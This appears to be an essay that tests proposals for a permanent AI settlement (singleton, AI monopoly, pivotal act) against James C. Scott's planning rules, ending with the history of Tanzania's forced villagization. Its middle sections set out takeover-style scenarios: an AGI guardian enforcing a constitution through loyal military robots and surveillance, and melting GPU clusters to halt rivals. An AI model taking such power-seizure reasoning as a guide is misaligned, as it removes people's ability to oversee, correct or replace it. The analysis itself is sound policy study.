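# James C. Scott's four planning rules and proposals for a permanent AI settlement

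## Scott's four rules and the three AI proposals

James C. Scott (1936–2024) was a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale University. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he examined large schemes, such as Soviet collectivization and Tanzania's compulsory villages, in which governments tried to improve people's lives but did great harm. The concluding chapter gives four rules for planners: take small steps, favor reversibility, plan on surprises, and plan on human inventiveness.

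Scott had farms, forests and cities in mind, but his rules are also relevant to plans for controlling artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers on AI fear that a sufficiently powerful system could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. Several of their proposals could amount to a permanent settlement, an arrangement that decides for good who may build or control advanced AI. Three ideas recur in this literature. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. An AI monopoly is an arrangement in which only one body may develop the most advanced systems. A pivotal act is a decisive action, usually the use of a powerful AI to stop anyone from building a dangerous one.

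### How well-meant schemes failed

Scott came to the subject of planning while trying to understand why states have so often been at odds with people who move around, such as nomads, slash-and-burn farmers and runaway slaves. He came to see official efforts to settle these people as part of a wider undertaking he calls legibility, in which officials rearrange a society so that they can count, tax and conscript its people. Permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land registers all serve this purpose.

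Scott's model case is scientific forestry, which took shape in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Officials there viewed a forest chiefly as the revenue its timber would yield each year. That figure left out fodder, medicinal bark, grazing, and most of the plants and animals. Such a narrow view does limited damage until the state has the power to remake the forest to match it. Scott judges a forest of one species and one age, cleared of all debris, to be an ecological disaster in the long run.

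Simplification is an ordinary tool of government, and public welfare depends on it as much as a police state does. Scott argues that a full-fledged disaster needs three further elements. The first is high modernism, his name for excessive confidence in redesigning society from above on scientific principles. The second is an authoritarian state that will use its full coercive power to carry out the design. The third is a civil society too weak to resist, which war, revolution and economic collapse tend to produce. Scott finds all three in China's Great Leap Forward, in Soviet collectivization, and in the forced villagization of Tanzania, Mozambique and Ethiopia.

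Scott describes high modernism as a faith whose followers borrowed the prestige of science without its scepticism. Planners, engineers and architects were especially open to it, and it had followers on the political left and right. He thinks it could spur reform where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens in a parliamentary society, so he does not consider it dangerous in itself. He calls its failures tragedies because most of the planners sincerely wanted to improve the human condition. His shortest explanation of the failures is that the planners thought they were far smarter and more farsighted than they were, and thought their subjects were far more stupid than they were.

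The planners overlooked mētis, a Greek word that Scott uses for practical knowledge that people gain by experience and can hardly write down. Workers in a work-to-rule strike can bring a factory almost to a halt by following the official rules to the letter and doing nothing else, because production relies on habits and improvisations that no rulebook contains. Scott also cites a study of two East German factories before 1989. Each depended on two employees of modest rank whose work the official plan did not recognize. One improvised repairs to keep old machinery running, and the other travelled the country bartering soap powder, wine and cosmetics for spare parts that the official supply system had failed to deliver.

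Scott objects to a planning mentality that leaves no room for local knowledge, but he says he is "emphatically not making a blanket case" against bureaucratic planning, or even against high modernism. He does not romanticize local knowledge, which often comes with domination and exclusion. He also denies that his evidence favors free markets, because large-scale capitalism also imposes uniformity. Outside the extreme cases, he leaves readers to weigh the benefits of each state intervention against its harms.

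### The four rules

The rules assume that planners cannot know in advance what their interventions will do. Scott illustrates the right attitude with a nutrition leaflet from the Yale health clinic. Its writers noted that researchers had discovered many essential nutrients in the previous two decades and would presumably discover more. They therefore recommended as varied a diet as possible, assuming that variety would supply some of the essential nutrients nobody had yet identified. Scott thinks it is rare for advice to start, as this did, from what its writers do not know.

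Planners of large schemes could perhaps guess the immediate effects of their actions, but they could not calculate the second- and third-order effects or how these would interact. Their models left out droughts, wars, epidemics and oil embargoes. The planners tried to adjust when such things happened, but the first intervention had been so large that they could not correct many of their mistakes. Scott observes that Friedrich Hayek, a critic of the command economy from the right, and the anarchist Peter Kropotkin agreed only on the limits of foresight.

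From this Scott derives "a few rules of thumb" that could make development planning less prone to disaster. He offers only "something along the following lines" and adds that reforming development practice point by point is hardly his main goal.

Scott's first rule is to take small steps. A planner who cannot foresee the consequences of an intervention should, wherever possible, make a small move, stand back and observe before planning the next one. Scott borrows an example from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote that a mouse can walk away from a fall down a thousand-yard mineshaft that would kill a rat, a man or a horse. Scott applies the point to interventions, because people can try again after a small one goes wrong. The pause matters as much as the size, since a hundred small steps taken without stopping to observe are in effect one large step.

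Scott's next rule is reversibility. He advises planners to prefer interventions that they can easily undo if these turn out to be mistakes, and to take particular care with ecosystems, because people understand so little of how the parts interact. He quotes the conservationist Aldo Leopold, for whom the first rule of intelligent tinkering was "to keep all the parts". Someone who takes a clock apart can restore it only if they still have the old pieces, so the chance to reverse a change depends on what people preserved when they made it. It also matters that the change can be undone "easily". Governments can undo many things with enough effort and resources, so applying the rule means considering how much effort, money and time a reversal would take, and who has the power to carry it out.

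Scott's rule to plan on surprises favors plans that leave the most room for the unforeseen. A farming scheme might choose and prepare land that can grow any of several crops. Housing can be flexible enough for families whose structure or way of living changes, and a factory can have a layout that allows for new processes and product lines. In each case the planner gives up something now, perhaps yield or floor space, to be able to respond to events that nobody can yet predict.

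Under Scott's last rule, to plan on human inventiveness, planners should always assume that people who join a project later will have, or will develop, the experience and insight to improve its design. This assumption is the remedy for the contempt Scott found in the great schemes. If mētis grows with practice, the people who live under a plan will eventually know things about it that its planners did not.

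Scott's four rules overlap, but a plan can satisfy one and break another. Shooting the last breeding pair of a species is a small step that no one can reverse, while a government can lift a nationwide curfew overnight, even though imposing it is a large step. A factory may have adaptable machines and still give its workers no say in how to use them. Judging a proposal "too ambitious" overall would hide these differences, which is a reason to apply the rules one at a time. They are also rules of thumb. The first applies only "wherever possible", and the second asks planners only to prefer what they can easily undo.

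### Singleton, monopoly and pivotal act

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He uses it for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

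The definition leaves open how the agency governs. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. So would a friendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, if nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom even counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to hold the same basic values. He stresses that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it should do. A machine in this role might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and remain almost undetectable in daily life.

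Bostrom groups these arrangements under one term because they would all be able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but says it might be a bad one. The breadth of the concept makes it hard to test by Scott's rules, because a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both be singletons but could score very differently on the fourth rule.

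An AI monopoly is more definite, and its advocates have drawn up plans for one. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international body that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. States that signed the treaty would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Cloud-computing companies would enforce it, since they already track the size of the jobs they run. To make the ban last, members would also monitor the supply of specialized chips and withhold them from states that stayed outside the treaty or broke its rules. Developers of narrow AI, which does one kind of task, could continue their work.

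The consortium would work slowly. Researchers in a highly secure facility, with no internet connection, would first try to build provably safe systems about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. They would move on to somewhat more capable systems only after succeeding, and if they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Every member state would share in the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centre, and they do not address whether governments would ever agree to such a moratorium.

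*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, is a recent and looser successor. Its model is Intelsat, the international consortium for communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found the project and ban frontier training runs outside it, and the project would hire one or more existing companies to do the development. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. Forethought presents the scheme as work in progress and probably wrong in its specifics. It wants "at least a short-term monopoly" on AGI but also wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible,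 so the draft treaty sets up an interim arrangement. The proposal belongs among the monopolies, but it is doubtful that it counts as a permanent settlement.

The term pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It refers to an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky chose such a distant date to stop people from describing any useful piece of work as decisive because it might contribute something to a good outcome. In one comparison, he likens AI development to dealing from a deck in which the few aces are superintelligences, good or bad. Dealing one percent more slowly would make no important difference, but a card that raised the share of good aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal.

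One worked example imagines an AI of limited scope that can scan human brains and run them as software. Its operators use it to copy fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of thought takes less than four days. The researchers could then study how to make AI safe without racing everyone else. They might still fail to save the world, but the act would greatly change the odds. Nobody in this example takes control of anyone else's AI. The version that matters for a permanent settlement is the more usual one, in which whoever first has a powerful AI uses it to prevent all others from building dangerous AI.

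A pivotal act is an event, a monopoly is an institution and a singleton is a world order, but one can lead to another. Bostrom describes how an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep its rivals from catching up. This would amount to a pivotal act if the result were good, and Bostrom regards a singleton as a plausible outcome. A monopoly might become a singleton more gradually. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global AI project, with everyone else still under restriction, and lists as a drawback that the project could become powerful relative to any single signatory state. If the project held the only superintelligence, it would be well placed to acquire the powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton, whether or not its founders intended it.

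The sequence is not inevitable. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) ask what happens once a company, a country or a coalition has built AGI, and one of their answers is "not much". In that scenario, progress meets bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments cope. A first mover would then have no lead with which to found anything.

### High modernism in debates on AI safety

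Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has already used Scott's vocabulary on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. He noticed that in fiction by members of that community, the hero tends to win by gaining the power to design a new world order from scratch. He called this "a very High Modernist mindset" and found it ominous, much as he would if nineteenth-century Marxist novels always ended in a communist revolution. When someone replied that the worlds in these stories are so terrible that seizing power is the ethical choice, he answered that the writers had chosen to make them that way.

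One participant in the exchange moved from fiction to strategy, recalling that taking over the world for good reasons had been MIRI's actual plan, under names such as "pivotal act". Ngo distinguished two ways of improving the world. One is to select the best of all possible worlds, which first requires absolute power. The other is to nudge the existing world a little at a time, among other people who are also trying to influence it. The second is close to Scott's first rule. Another participant said that a good ruler should know how the subjects live and what they care about. This drew the objection that it was "still totally High Modernist", and the proposed remedy was to share power and give some of it up, as a president does by leaving after a second term.

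Ngo's critics replied that a lasting balance among several powers is unrealistic in many settings, and that one to three armies of superintelligent AIs may soon transform the planet regardless of what anyone prefers. They argued that the stories merely reflect what their authors expect. A participant on the other side pointed out that the system of sovereign states has proved quite durable. If the critics are right, the advice against concentrating power is much weaker, but Scott's premise still holds, because whoever ended up with such power would be no better than past planners at foreseeing its consequences.

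It is also uncertain how well the label fits the proposals. Legibility is a strong element of MAGIC. A count of arithmetic operations stands in for a model's danger, much as timber revenue stood in for the forest, and a directory of chips would record computing power as a land register recorded fields. The confidence Scott describes is harder to find. Hausenloy and colleagues state the limitations of each part of their plan and warn that computation may become a poor measure as algorithms improve. A treaty under which member states vote is not an authoritarian state either, although a company or government that carried out a pivotal act alone would consult nobody.

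Participants in the LessWrong exchange discussed a mindset but did not work through the four rules. No one seems to have published a test of these three AI proposals against each rule. The verdicts in the following sections are therefore inferences from Scott's text and the proposals, and should not be attributed to Scott or to the proposals' advocates.

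## How the proposals are designed to be permanent

Permanence has a different role in each of the three proposals. Yudkowsky made it part of his test for a pivotal act. Bostrom's singleton would have powers that could keep it in place forever, although he does not require it to last. The planners of an AI monopoly need permanence because other people can build the same technology whenever the controls lapse.

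### Why a delay is not a pivotal act

A delay does not pass the billion-year test. In Yudkowsky's analogy of a deck of cards, dealing more slowly does not change which cards come up or their order. Only a card that changes what remains in the deck, or ends the deal, makes a lasting difference. Yudkowsky imagines a joker that permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace. He calls this card astronomically significant but not necessarily good, and it would block good aces as well as bad ones.

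He applied the criterion strictly when someone suggested a nuclear strike on every semiconductor factory on Earth. He replied that this would be big but not pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let old computers run AGI, and everyone would face the same problem again. One reader objected that this depends on how close the danger is. For someone who expects AI to kill everybody within six months to two years, ten more years would give researchers five to twenty times as long to make AI safe. The objection has force. A delay can count if people use it to change the underlying situation, so the dispute is about how much they would achieve in that time.

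Yudkowsky's example of an act that would qualify is using microscopic machines to melt every large cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI systems. The machines would also stop anyone from building a new system with more than one GPU in a network. He wrote that this "really actually suspends AGI development indefinitely pending an unlock".

The last three words mean that the ban would have no end date, but somebody could lift it. Yudkowsky did not say who could do so or what would persuade them. An earlier list of his examples included preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily". The billion-year test therefore requires a permanent result, but not necessarily a permanent ban. If researchers learned to build safe AI while the ban was in force, the safe AI could make the lasting difference and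 the ban could be lifted. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* gives a stricter reading, in which the act must ensure that nobody ever creates an unsafe superintelligence. A ban that meets this standard can end only when something else prevents unsafe superintelligence equally well.

In his essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses melting GPUs as a rough gauge of how much power an adequate act would take, not as a recommendation. The example also shows how a single act can become a continuing task. Critics pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that chip designers could study the machines doing the melting and develop hardware that fooled them. The operators would have to keep responding. One critic expected the nearest government to arrest the team and confiscate its AGI as soon as the act took place. Yudkowsky accepts that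 the difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever it takes to prevent things from "falling over immediately afterwards". An act that had to hold for decades would need something like a standing institution behind it, and would then begin to resemble a monopoly or a singleton.

### Singletons and the meaning of lock-in

A singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, so no one can remove it without its consent. It need not always use this power, so a democratic world republic might be a singleton and still vote to dissolve itself. Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies advanced far enough to stop internal challenges from emerging.

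Bostrom did not explain in detail how this would work. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supplied much of the missing argument in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a complex set of values without loss, and to build institutions that would pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They focus on feasibility and only briefly discuss whether anyone would choose to do this.

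They define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is a wave of space settlement in which independent groups leave in different directions and lose any chance of coordinating again, which would rule out a singleton.

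The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilization are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it raises the question of who would be unable to make the change. For example, the rulers of a future state might be able to reform it tomorrow but have arranged matters so that neither they nor their successors will ever want to. The outcome is then settled even though they could still change it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) treats this as a central case the concept should cover.

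Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that defining lock-in by probability does not distinguish a rash decision to impose one person's present opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and would still listen to a new argument. For the same reason, a settlement with an exit that nobody ever uses could count as lock-in just as much as one with no exit.

The arrangement that causes a lock-in also doesn't have to last. Forethought gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but the outcome could still have narrowed the range of possible futures. By the same reasoning, a monopoly that lasted only twenty years could lock in a great deal if the first superintelligence appeared during that time.

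### A constitution that an AGI enforces

The most concrete design for a permanent order is a constitution with an AGI as its guardian. Forethought condenses the longer argument of Finnveden and colleagues into four steps. This summary begins with a dominant power, perhaps a country, company, alliance or world government, that wants to keep some constitution in force indefinitely.

The first step is to align an AGI with the constitution, so that it understands the text and aims to enforce it. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than a company in a race does. Systems of roughly human ability would be enough. Because the institution could forbid rival AI, its own systems could be slow and expensive, and its engineers could take as long as they liked to inspect them. The AGI would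 not have to match its makers' intentions perfectly. If its task were to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction, for instance, it could judge some borderline cases differently from its makers as long as it stopped every flagrant one.

Storing the constitution in a mind has an advantage over writing it down. The people who wrote the Bible recorded too little of their views for anyone to know what they would think of a dilemma created by a new technology. An AGI that had spent a long time discussing unusual cases with the founders could answer questions that the founders never considered.

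Next, the dominant power gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country directly, or engineers could design every military and police robot to obey the constitution, prevent others from violating it, and consult the guardian when the text is unclear. The robots would also watch for anyone trying to build armed machines with a different loyalty.

The third step is to store copies of the AGI in many places. Even a few copies protect data well. If random damage has a 1 percent chance of corrupting any one copy, and a computer keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the result is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. With five copies, the figure falls to about 0.001 percent. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a single fire could destroy every copy kept in the same building. If the copies are spread across the Earth, only a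 worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

An AGI has to learn about a changing world to do useful work, and what it learns might alter its goals even if its hardware never makes an error. Copying cannot remove this danger, so as a last step the institution would reload the original AGI from time to time and have it examine the ones in service. Forethought compares this to a country that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

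Finnveden and colleagues suggest further precautions. The institution could run several copies of the original, give each the facts in a different order, and check whether they reach the same verdict. It could frequently reset working systems to a tested state. If an argument kept causing the copies to disagree, the institution could choose a safe but inferior option and avoid the subject afterward. If preventing drift were its highest priority, it could halt philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress, to keep new questions from arising.

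The authors consider their arguments about preserving information and defending a dominant institution solid. They are less certain that engineers could align an AGI and keep it aligned, because there may be sources of drift the authors have not identified. They are most confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely and still count as stable. Leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

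A dominant power is the simplest starting point but may not be necessary. According to Forethought, two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that all military and police AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty's terms. This matters for the AI monopolies because their founders would sign a treaty rather than become subjects of a world state. Such a treaty could outlast the governments that signed it.

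### What has brought regimes down so far

Little in history supports the idea that a political order can last forever. Finnveden and colleagues reply that most of the forces that have brought down governments would be absent in a world with AGI and a single dominant institution.

Foreign states are one such force. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years because other countries defeated it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without fighting. Japan had almost given up firearms until an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A world government would have no foreigners to threaten it or make its citizens envious. MacAskill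 and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, conclude that its constitution could last for an extremely long time. Bostrom lists the same influences as safeguards that a bad singleton would lack, since no one could leave it, invade it or set it a better example.

Leaders also die, and their successors often want something different. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the evidence is mixed. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicated that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people did not age. An AGI would not age. Forethought asks readers to imagine that Stalin could have copied his own mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

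Rebellions succeed mostly when soldiers and police join them or stand aside. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. If machines carried out every essential task, a general strike or a mutiny would achieve nothing. An uprising could then succeed only by defeating the regime's united forces, and Finnveden and colleagues think surveillance could prevent that. In an extreme version, a separate loyal AGI would watch each person. They believe much less surveillance would suffice, provided the regime kept others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space. Forethought adds that rulers might design a population that approved of them and would need no watching.

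New technology has also changed what people value and who holds power. Farming favored hierarchy, for example, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once people had invented everything important. It might matter less even before then, since a new device is unlikely to let a weak faction overtake an institution that commands any number of loyal AGIs.

The argument makes a good case that past instability is weak evidence about a world without rivals, mortality or human soldiers, but it is weaker as a forecast because it covers only the known causes of collapse. Finnveden and colleagues say their list of causes is not exhaustive. Their main uncertainty about attacks on a dominant institution is cybersecurity, since a hack that would do limited harm in a divided world might spread everywhere in a centralized one.

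### How small the yearly risk must be

To be permanent, a regime needs a very low yearly risk of falling. Suppose that a regime has the same chance, *p*, of falling in every year. Its chance of surviving for *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years and about a 0.004 percent chance, or one in 23,000, of lasting 1,000 years.

| Yearly risk of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
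|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To have a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime needs a yearly risk of failure of about one in 10,000. To have the same chance of lasting a million years, it needs a yearly risk of about one in ten million. No government has existed long enough to demonstrate a risk that low, so confidence in it would have to come from understanding the mechanism that keeps the regime in place. The steps in the AGI-enforced constitution matter so much because if they left even a small yearly chance of failure, the constitution would eventually fail.

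The risk does not have to be tiny at the start, however. Forethought describes how a world government could reach "lock-in escape velocity". The government might initially be secure for only ten years, but if it used those years to make itself secure for another twenty, and those twenty to gain a further forty, it could stay in power indefinitely.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. A government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, the first period is a decade, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. Its chance of surviving seven periods, or 1,270 years, is about 48 percent. If it instead had a 90 percent chance of surviving each decade, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in 650,000.

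Doubling the periods is not enough for permanence, because a regime with a 10 percent risk of falling in every period will eventually fall. The risk per period also has to shrink. If it started at 10 percent and halved each period, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of never falling. Finnveden and colleagues make the related point that an institution could become more stable gradually, as it gained experience with AGI and became surer of its values, so there might be no single moment when anyone decided to make it permanent.

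A similar calculation supports permanence. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance is 63 percent within 1,000 years and more than 99.99 percent within 10,000. Finnveden and colleagues consider this a solid reason to expect some features of society to stabilize eventually. An advocate of a permanent settlement could add that it is better to choose the stable state than to drift into one. But the calculation doesn't show when a society will stabilize, and it is no reason to hurry if a later generation would choose better.

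### Why a monopoly must keep out future rivals

An AI monopoly becomes harder to maintain as more organizations become able to train leading models. When Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC in 2023, few could. They cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips. They expected the number to grow as chips became cheaper and more powerful, so they added controls on the chip supply, which they thought would make the ban "sustainable in the long-term".

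Better algorithms add to the problem by reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the legal limit over time. If the computation needed halved every year, the limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 10²¹ after ten years and 10¹⁸ after twenty. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a machine with eight high-end chips cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022 and could perform at least 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, it would take more than 30 years to reach the original limit, less than twelve days (and about $2,800) to reach the limit set after ten years, and 17 minutes to reach the limit set after twenty.

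The rate of halving is an assumption, but the direction is not in much doubt. As progress reduced the equipment needed, a monopoly that began by watching a few dozen companies would have to watch more and more people. If it ever stopped, the first outsiders with the means could build what it had forbidden. It would therefore have to exclude rivals for as long as anyone could rebuild the technology.

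*Taking control* (2023) gives MAGIC the task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. Hausenloy and colleagues would bar its scientists from similar work after they leave and threaten them with prison if they disclose secrets. Even safety research would need vetting before release, because a technique that makes a smaller model more capable could make the largest existing models far more dangerous.

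Still, permanence is more a consequence of the plan than a declared aim. Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC as groundwork for long-term regulation and as one of several possible scenarios. They set no date or test for ending the monopoly, but they also do not say that it must last forever. They leave open whether outsiders could build their own provably safe systems once MAGIC had done so.

### The case for permanence

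Advocates of lasting control have serious reasons for it, and the most important is that a single defector could undo everyone else's restraint. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supposes that within two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too, followed by weaker and weaker actors. An agreement among all the powerful actors to hold back "just delays this time limit". It would remove the limit only if both hardware and software progress stopped completely everywhere. He rejects building a weak and harmless AI for the same reason, because it would not stop someone else from building a dangerous one a few months later.

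The risk of defection accumulates over time, as the risk to survival does. If 30 actors could each build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 26 percent in the first year and 95 percent within ten years. Real actors watch and influence one another, so their choices are not independent, but the calculation shows why near-universal restraint offers limited protection. Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on his premise that one such system would be fatal. If people could contain and learn from a disaster caused by a dangerous AI, a single defection would not be final, and a less complete ban might be enough.

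Knowledge is also hard to get rid of. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, and writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

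He illustrates this with an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who discovers the method, wants his colleagues to stop publishing related work. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Even if civilization collapsed and people forgot the method, they would rediscover it when they took up nuclear physics again. For the same reason, a ban on AI could not rely on destroying chips or files, and someone would have to keep enforcing it.

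This leads to a third reason, that a lapse would restart the race, possibly in worse conditions, since hardware and general science would probably have advanced during the ban. More actors could then join in, and each would have less time to be careful. Finnveden and colleagues add a defensive reason. If permanent control is possible at all, someone with cruel or foolish values might achieve it, and preventing that may require some stability.

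Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes these concerns. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible acts, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if it greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

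One of his examples is a race between AI developers to build superintelligence. The leader might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival who will take greater risks. The outcome could be a disaster even if each developer acted sensibly from its own point of view. Solving this problem would take an authority that could bind all the competitors. Better policing within countries would not solve it, because the competitors might be states.

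Bostrom thinks the general remedy is extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance. As an example of such policing, he imagines that everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for signs of an attack. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of the world's output. He argues that governments should not count on building these capacities at the last moment, because decades of negotiation have achieved only limited nuclear disarmament and a new danger might leave them only days or hours to respond. They could build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused, although he admits that merely having it would make oppression more likely.

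This is a strong argument for a standing capacity to act, but not an endorsement of a singleton or of any particular AI monopoly. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall, and he deliberately says little about their dangers. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could end in devastation. It is not a reason to make taxation, culture or the rest of politics permanent as well.

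The hypothesis also does not imply that every danger lasts forever. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when people discover a destructive method, and it closes when protection against that method becomes affordable or when people lose the ability to use it. The world becomes permanently vulnerable only if no protection is possible and technology does not regress. The case for permanent AI controls therefore depends on whether there will ever be a defense that works even when some developers are reckless, a technical question that nobody has answered. If there will be, the controls need to last only until it arrives, which would be the natural time for Yudkowsky's "unlock".

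## Take small steps: can control of AI be settled by degrees?

A small step, in Scott's sense, does limited damage if it turns out to be a mistake, and the planner stops to see what happened before choosing the next one. Some advocates of a pivotal act think people could not settle who controls AI through a series of such steps, because any step small enough to be safe would also be useless.

### What counts as small

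A slow step can still be a large one. A canal may take ten years to dig, but engineers learn little about its effect on the river until the water flows, and by then they have spent the money. By contrast, a shop can try out a new price in an afternoon. A step that takes little effort can also be large. One person can release a few rabbits on an island in an hour and ruin its vegetation for good. Scott's rule also differs from caution, since a cautious planner may do nothing, while Scott's planner acts in order to learn.

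Scott gives the example of erosion control in Japan, which the agricultural scientist Albert Howard compared to a game of chess. A forest engineer studies an eroding valley, builds one or more small dams, and waits to see how the valley responds. Depending on the result, the engineer may add another dam, enlarge the first or build retaining walls, and then wait again. Scott adds that a novice could not do this, because it takes someone who has been surprised many times to interpret the response to one step well enough to choose the next.

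The philosopher Karl Popper had given similar advice in the 1940s, when he defended "piecemeal social engineering". He wanted reformers to tackle the most urgent evils one at a time and compare the results with what they had expected. If they rebuilt a whole society at once, he argued, they could not tell which change had caused which result. Unlike Popper, the political scientist Charles Lindblom was largely describing what officials already do when he wrote about "muddling through". They compare a few limited options, try one and revise it, because their knowledge is fragmentary and they cannot neatly separate means from ends.

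### A step too large to correct

The resettlement of rural Tanzania in the 1970s shows what happens without either feature. At independence, about 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived in scattered homes. President Julius Nyerere wanted them in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. At first, he intended the change to be gradual and voluntary. A few families would move closer together and plant a communal plot, and their success would attract others.

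The government began with pilot schemes, but officials turned many of them into showpieces. One settlement of 300 people received four bulldozers, nine tractors and about fifteen administrators and specialists, so no one could learn from it what an ordinary village could achieve. Most of the early schemes failed. In 1970 Nyerere decided that everyone in the dry region of Dodoma should move within fourteen months. Planning teams had one day to plan each village, and officials made it known that only people living in the villages would receive famine relief.

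In December 1973 Nyerere made village living compulsory throughout the country. By his own figures, 2.0 million people lived in villages in 1973 and 9.1 million in June 1975, an increase of about 300,000 a month. The total later reached 13 million, in 7,684 villages. Part of the increase existed only on paper, because officials in some prosperous areas declared existing settlements to be planned villages. Scott estimates that the campaign relocated at least 5 million people.

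Planners moved quickly partly because they hoped the shock would break farmers' ties to their old way of life. Regions also competed to report the highest numbers. One official said he had given up a selective approach because nobody wanted to lag behind. About 60 percent of the new villages were on semiarid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation. Farm production suffered badly, and the country needed huge food imports from 1973 through 1975. Nyerere calculated that the money spent on these imports would have bought a cow for every family.

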